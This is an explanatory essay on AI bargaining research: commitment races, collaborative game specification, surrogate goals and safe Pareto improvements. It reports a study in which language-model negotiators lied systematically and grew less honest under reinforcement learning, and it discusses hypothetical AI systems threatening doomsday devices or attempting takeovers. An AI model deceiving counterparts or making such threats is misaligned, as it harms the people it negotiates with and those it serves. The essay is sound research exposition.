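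A different test, such as watching the responder play once in complete anonymity, might separate the two motives. But a responder that suspected it was being watched would have a reason to act as if it hated unfairness. Clifton points out that agents often deliberately hide their private information, which makes them harder to learn about than most other things. There is also more to learn, because an agent may need to model what the other believes about it, what the other thinks it believes, and so on.

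DiGiovanni's more recent CLR article, *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), extends the argument from private information to strategies. Suppose one agent, Alice, tries to predict how another, Bob, will bargain. She can study his past decisions, but he has since revised the beliefs behind them, and he probably had less at stake. Bayesian Nash equilibrium does not capture this uncertainty, because it assumes each player knows how every type of opponent would act. Highly rational agents might try to predict each other by introspection, but DiGiovanni thinks this would work only among agents that reason alike, since there are many ways to reason without making a clear mistake.

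Bob may even prefer to stay ignorant. Suppose he could look up Alice's binding bargaining plan on a trusted server before choosing his own. Looking would let him avoid a clash, but it would also suggest that he was willing to adapt to her demands. Alice can therefore write a plan that demands more from anyone who looks first. If Bob expects this, he may commit without looking and accept some risk of conflict. This explains more exactly why commitment races could persist among agents that can make conditional commitments and share their private information.

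There is some evidence that AI agents form different beliefs in strategic settings. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund, when the outcome depended partly on what other investors did. Investors trained by Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method, coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Investors based on language models understood the structure of the equilibria but held differing beliefs, which weakened their coordination. The investors were not bargaining or making threats, so the experiment supports the premise of Clifton's argument more than its conclusion.

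### Is the problem really about priors?

Shah's objection, that the real difficulty is not knowing one's partner, applies to selecting priors as well as equilibria. He agreed in the April 2020 Alignment Newsletter that both selection problems were hard, but argued in the comments under Clifton's post that the formal framing was misleading. He reasoned that if A and B each have precise probabilities about the other, then A's beliefs must include beliefs about itself, which he took to be impossible.

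Michael Dennis, another AI researcher, replied that game theorists can avoid this regress. Each agent assigns probabilities to the same list of possible worlds, and each world specifies both the outside facts and what every agent remembers. Beliefs about beliefs then follow from these probabilities, even if the agents' priors differ. Clifton agreed that a common prior avoids the regress, and added that choosing the common prior is the prior selection problem.

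Shah also worried that the framing would encourage solutions that work only for ideal reasoners. Dennis worried more about solutions that fail even for ideal reasoners, and wanted to get the ideal case right before making the methods robust to error. Clifton defended the formal approach partly because it shows that the problem remains even when agents are perfect Bayesian reasoners.

Shah's most useful point was that outcomes should be fairly good if even one of the agents knows its partner. The threat example supports this, since a threatener that knew the target's probability was 0.1 would not have made the threat, whatever the target knew about the threatener. So the agents do not need a common prior as long as the threatener is right about the target. But given the weak identifiability argument, the threatener may not be able to learn the target's probability by observation.

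Clifton answered that developers can coordinate on the features that matter for bargaining before their agents meet, so that each agent knows its partner. Dennis expected that developers could agree on much less than their agents would need for every situation. He thought agents would need some shared priors and some ability to cope when priors differ.

### Agreeing on a model of the game

*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes a way for agents to settle such differences when they meet. In this procedure, called CGS, the agents first agree on a model of their situation and then use it to reach a deal. It has four steps.

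1. Each agent reports its own model of the game, including the options, the payoffs and, where necessary, the probabilities of different types. It may distort the report in its own favour.
2. Each agent compares the other's report with its own model. If the two differ too much, it suspects a lie, refuses to continue and falls back on its default strategy.
3. If both accept, they combine the reports, for example by averaging the payoffs.
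4. They apply a rule to the combined game that picks out a single outcome, such as the equilibrium with the largest total payoff.

In the threat example, the agents would use CGS to agree on the probability that the threatener is committed. Clifton intended CGS for agents with limited computing power, which cannot work out every model the other side might hold. Their developers can simulate many encounters in advance and train them to use a simple procedure that works despite differences between their models.

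Clifton illustrated CGS with a noisy version of Chicken. Each agent sees the payoffs with a random error, as though it had estimated them from data. By default, each agent finds the equilibrium with the largest total payoff in its own version of the game and plays its part in it. The errors determine which agent each one thinks should dare, so they often disagree. They both dare, and crash, a quarter of the time.

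With CGS, each agent can distort its report of one number, player 1's payoff from daring while player 2 swerves. Player 1 gains by overstating this number and player 2 by understating it. Each agent can distort its report by 0, σ/3, 2σ/3 or σ, where σ is the typical size of the errors. The agents average their reports if these differ by less than 8σ. Clifton ran 1,000 simulations, treated the choice of distortion as a game between the two developers, and found a single equilibrium.

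Once the agents have combined their reports, they apply the same rule to the same game, so they cannot both dare. Equal exaggerations in opposite directions also cancel out in the average. But the simulation hardly tests the defence against lying. If σ is the standard deviation of the errors, two reports would almost never differ by 8σ, even if both agents exaggerated as much as they could. The simulation's cap on distortions limited the lying, and real negotiators would not face one. Clifton says he chose the cutoff "by fiddling around" and that developers would have to optimise it in training.

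A stricter cutoff would deter larger lies, but it would also turn away honest agents whose estimates happened to be far apart. Those agents would go back to their default strategies and often crash. Clifton accepts that some such failures are unavoidable, because a threat to walk away deters lying only if agents sometimes carry it out.

### What could go wrong with CGS

Agents that agree on a model can still end up in conflict. If the model includes private information or weak commitments, its equilibrium may involve some fighting. The shared model may also be wrong. Clifton imagines agents that underestimate the chance of a false alarm about a nuclear launch. They might put their weapons on a sensitive trigger because they wrongly believe that a launch is almost impossible.

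The training could also have side effects. An agent that learns CGS learns to write down a utility function, a numerical measure of what it wants, and to maximise it. It might do the same in situations unrelated to bargaining, where single-minded maximising is a familiar safety concern. Clifton therefore wants CGS to preserve the safe features a system already has, including alignment and myopia, a lack of concern for long-run consequences.

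Describing a real dispute as a formal game is also difficult in practice. Clifton suggests extracting a model from an agent's existing behaviour, then using a high-quality simulator to test different ways of reporting it. Agreement could be slow if the models of the game are large. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) analyses how agents can become aligned without assuming that they share priors. Even for fully rational agents with unlimited computing power, the time required grows in proportion to the number of possible tasks, which is often astronomically large. Agents using CGS on a complicated dispute might face a similar obstacle, although the analysis concerns alignment rather than bargaining.

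CGS also leaves developers with much of the coordination problem it was meant to solve, because they must train their agents to use it and to combine reports and choose an outcome in compatible ways. Clifton's formal version assumes that both developers train on the same range of situations and that their agents later face that range too, which he calls "extremely unrealistic". In the Center on Long-Term Risk overview, he says that although CGS does not remove incompatible commitments, it gives developers a fairly clear target to coordinate on. They may find it easier to agree on a formal rule for choosing deals than on how their agents should negotiate in ordinary language.

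Nobody appears to have developed or tested CGS since 2021. The closest recent evidence is about honesty, which CGS would need. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language models bargained in pairs where one side knew more than the other. The informed side was systematically dishonest and the other side was somewhat credulous, though the lies did not win better deals. Reinforcement learning on bargaining results made the models better negotiators but less honest. CGS can tolerate some dishonesty, but only if agents learn to reject suspicious reports, and these models tended to believe them.

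CLR's work has moved away from trying to give agents the same beliefs. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni leaves out private information for simplicity and does not assume that agents predict each other's commitments accurately. He does not expect private information to change much about which remedies are most promising. In 2021, however, it seemed to Clifton that surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something harmless, also required a shared model of the game, and he hoped that CGS could supply one.

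## Can the damage be limited when no deal is reached?

Some negotiations between AI systems will fail however well developers prepare, so Clifton's post also describes work on making these failures less harmful. The central idea is the surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally cares about.

The post illustrates this with a harmless button. Suppose again that a threatener demands resources, and that the target would lose 2 by giving in and 10 if the threatener carried out its threat. Before anyone threatens it, the target changes its preferences so that it also counts the threatener pressing a certain button as a loss of 10. The button has no other effect. The threatener can now threaten to press the button. If the target refuses and the threatener presses it, nothing the target originally valued is harmed.

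The threatener will accept the switch if the new threat works just as well and pressing the button is slightly less bad for it than carrying out the original threat. So the target has to give in to button threats exactly as often as it would have given in to the real ones. If the target gave in less often, the threatener would go back to the real threat, and if it gave in more often, it would lose more resources and attract more threats. If the threatener still doubts that the target minds the button being pressed, the target can compensate it for that risk by taking button threats as seriously as real threats that would be much worse for the threatener to carry out, according to DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which CLR published in April 2026.

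Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later in a blog post, the first published account of the idea, according to CLR's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar.

### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later generalised the idea to safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). An SPI is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whichever strategies from a given class they originally had. In an example from their paper *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each chooses whether to demand it and whether to send an army or only its leader.

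| | 2 demands, army | 2 refrains, army | 2 demands, leader | 2 refrains, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 demands, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **1 refrains, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **1 demands, leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **1 refrains, leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is better for each country whatever the other does, so both will raise one. That leaves the four cells at the top left, which form a version of Chicken in which war takes the place of the crash. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgment it trusts but whose choice it cannot predict.

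The parliaments can improve on this by giving new instructions together. They tell the commissions to send only leaders, and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were a war, worth −3 to each side. The commissions then face the same payoffs as in the military game, so they should make the same demands. But when both demand the desert, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3, and all other outcomes are worth the same as before. Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other's, because a country that sent an army against an unarmed rival would get 5.

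Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the commissions. First, a commission never picks an option that is worse than another no matter what the opponent does, and removing such options from the game doesn't change how it plays. Second, it plays two games the same way if they differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

Neither assumption depends on how likely war is, which is useful because the parliaments may disagree about that. Suppose each expects its own commission to win the desert, for a payoff of 2. No fixed agreement can satisfy both, since the two payoffs never add up to more than 2. Asking the parliaments what they expect would not help either, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) note in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, because each would gain by claiming to expect victory. Under the new instructions,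 both can keep expecting 2, and if both are wrong there is no war. The parliaments also don't need a shared idea of fairness, because the commissions still decide who gets the desert.

Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions, as with the button. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, two robots share a resource that one manages and the other has an incentive to steal. If the second robot's owner commits it not to steal, the managing robot can stop guarding the resource, and both work more efficiently.

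### Renegotiating after a clash

The parliaments in the Demand Game avoid estimating what will happen. An agent that makes such estimates might think it could do better without an SPI. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study such agents in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Each agent submits a computer program that can read the other agents' programs before it acts.

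The proposed solution is renegotiation. A renegotiation program follows the agent's original plan against any program that does not renegotiate. Against one that does, it makes the same demand as before, but if the demands clash, it proposes an outcome that is better for both agents. If the two proposals match, both programs carry out that outcome.

In the agenda, DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems bargaining over the values of a successor. System A plans to demand a 50 per cent share for its own values whatever happens. System B plans to demand 80 per cent and to trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so these plans end in doomsday. With renegotiation, both systems make the same demands, but each also proposes that if they cannot agree, both should try to take over without doomsday devices. One of them may still lose everything in that conflict,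 but both prefer it to the original result. Agents could also fall back on a war simulator like the one in Clifton's 2020 agenda, for which single combat between champions is a rough historical precedent.

But agents may insist on different fallbacks, which gives them a new bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by letting each program name a set of fallbacks it would accept. This set can depend on the other agent's program. If the two sets overlap, a rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Both programs have to use the same rule, but neither agent has a reason to prefer one rule to another.

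Their main theorem is that each agent can secure at least its lowest payoff among the Pareto-optimal outcomes, without giving up anything it expected to gain. Failed bargaining then leaves an agent no worse off than if it had conceded everything. In the first version of Chicken above, each driver loses 10 in a crash, and a driver who swerves while the other dares loses 1. Each driver can therefore secure an average of at least −1. Two stubborn drivers could get that average from a lottery in which they crash one time in ten and otherwise both swerve.

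Each driver can offer this without weakening its position. Driver 1 adds only fallbacks that give driver 2 an average of −1, which is what driver 2 would get by giving in. So driver 2 gains nothing by holding out for them, and driver 1 keeps its chance of winning outright. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation cannot guarantee anything better. A driver who is confident that the other will yield may refuse every fallback that rules out its own favourite result.

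The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agents choose their programs simultaneously and independently, and each program can check how the others would have responded to different programs. Each agent must also be certain that the others will not punish it for offering to renegotiate or for adding the extra fallbacks. An agent that expects to do equally well with or without the extra fallbacks must choose to include them. According to the agenda, unpublished work at CLR suggests that the core of the argument still holds when agents commit at different times, but DiGiovanni wants to check this more carefully. Checking how a program would have behaved may be harder to achieve, since nobody can reliably read a large neural network's bargaining strategy from its code.

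### Would a safety net invite higher demands?

Just as people with insurance sometimes take more risks, an agent that expects a mild fallback may demand more. If a clash no longer meant doomsday, B might ask for 90 per cent instead of 80, and A would regret having made conflict safer. DiGiovanni proposes that A take part only if B's demand is the same as it would have been had A stayed out. This condition, called participation independence, holds when the agents choose their programs simultaneously, because B cannot adjust its demand to A's choice.

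Under this condition, B can still demand more because it expects A to take part. In the agenda's example, an agent demands 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart joins the SPI, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would refuse. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires the agent to demand only 50. DiGiovanni is not sure that agents need to meet the stricter condition, but it would help if other AI systems turn out to refuse SPIs, because the agent would not have raised its demands in the expectation that they would take part.

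Agents that refuse to take part might also bargain harder against those that do, but the theorem assumes they won't. The argument for this assumption is that A can withhold the fallback from anyone who bargains harder, which removes the reason for doing so. DiGiovanni acknowledges two weaknesses in this argument. Opponents may respond to the fact that A uses SPIs rather than to the conditions A attaches. Also, the researcher Lukas Finnveden noticed that the algorithm behind the theorem offers its fallback too freely, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional looks like an easy fix, but when the agenda appeared, nobody had formally confirmed that it works.

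Vojta Kovarik, another researcher, objects that the usual examples are unrealistic because they leave out the larger context of each encounter. Kovarik imagines bandits who rob caravans and cannot tell which caravans use an SPI. As more caravans adopted one, attacks would become less harmful to the bandits on average, so the bandits would have reason to attack more often. This example depends on the bandits' ignorance. If a caravan could prove what policy it followed, bandits could respond to that policy instead of to the average across caravans.

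But proof of an agent's policy does not cover everything its principal did beforehand. Oesterheld describes a person who plans to hand their resources to an AI in 20 years and knows that it will use surrogate goals. It would be a problem if that knowledge changed the person's decisions in the meantime, such as how to train AI systems. Foreknowledge independence would rule this out, but other parties could hardly check whether the knowledge had influenced two decades of decisions.

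### Better than what?

Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the justification for SPIs. The new instructions in the Demand Game are better for both countries than telling the commissions to play the original game, but not necessarily better than every other instruction. A parliament that expected its rival to back down might prefer to order its commission to demand the desert with an army, whatever happened. Improving on the default is a good reason to adopt an SPI only if the agents would otherwise have followed the default.

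One reply is that an agent could adopt a surrogate goal first and decide on its other commitments afterwards. It would then care about the button when it chose its demands, so it would have no reason to provoke more threats than before. If it set its demands first, it could be reckless, because it would know that threats would later target a button it did not yet care about.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer another reply. Their renegotiation programs can start from any original plan, even an aggressive one, so the argument does not depend on a particular default. This deals with the gap within their model, but it requires the assumptions about beliefs and verification.

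### Weaker commitments and harder computations

Agents may not need to read each other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching how the players behave. The simplest is disarmament, a promise not to use certain options.

They also developed token games, in which players first make symbolic moves, such as writing down choices and revealing them together. These moves matter only because the players have promised to act in the real game according to the result. In their 2026 work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let players promise payments as well. Their example is a version of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede, giving player 1 a payoff of 8 and itself 0. Swerving is always better for player 2, so it would never concede unprompted.

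| Symbolic moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| 1 dares, 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | 2 concedes and 1 pays it 3 |
| 1 swerves, 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | 2 concedes and 1 pays it 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 2 concedes and 1 pays it 4 |

Each payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This preserves the strategic structure, so the players should choose as they would have in the original game, and neither ends up worse off.

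Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether a game has an SPI of the kind used in the Demand Game is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. The problem is much easier when players can attach any achievable payoffs to newly invented moves, as they can in some token games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also found an efficient method for token games with payments. In their experiments on randomly generated games, payments made SPIs substantially more common and more valuable. If the players can also sell bets on the token game to outsiders, an SPI exists in almost any game that is not constant-sum. These results suggest that the Demand Game is not a rare special case, though random games may differ a lot from real disputes.

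### CLR's programme in 2026

DiGiovanni expects that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophic conflict would probably use SPIs without anyone's help. The agenda addresses the risk that earlier systems or their overseers may rule out SPIs by mistake. This could happen through hasty commitments, as in a commitment race, or through a sensible safety rule. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then kills everyone who could give approval. The AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have avoided this by letting the AI adopt one without approval when it cannot reach any human.

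The agenda proposes testing whether current models make such mistakes, first in ordinary conversations, then in negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. The tests check whether models recommend commitments incompatible with SPIs, overlook an SPI that would clearly help, or misunderstand what an SPI is. CLR began by testing whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, and posted a brief report. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out next steps and a rough standard for what counts as an unambiguous failure.

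DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and does not know how well evidence from current models will apply to later ones. In CLR's informal experience as of April, models reasoned poorly about SPIs even with plenty of background material, although they helped with some conceptual tasks. The models have improved since then, and CLR is building a benchmark to track which parts of SPI research it can hand over to them.

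According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, SPIs are one of CLR's two research streams. The other stream studies personas (the character traits that language models show) and how training a model on one kind of behaviour affects its character elsewhere. CLR has decided to narrow this stream to malevolent personas. Six of CLR's eight summer fellows in 2026 worked on personas and one on SPIs. CLR said that very limited capacity was holding back its SPI work, and it planned a four-week online course in August to train and recruit people.

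The SPI stream continues the 2021 post's work on surrogate goals, and the persona stream addresses the post's concern that training could produce AI systems that want to cause harm. Neither stream continues the post's work on getting agents to choose the same equilibrium, although SPI research is still based on the premise that capable agents may never agree on what is fair.
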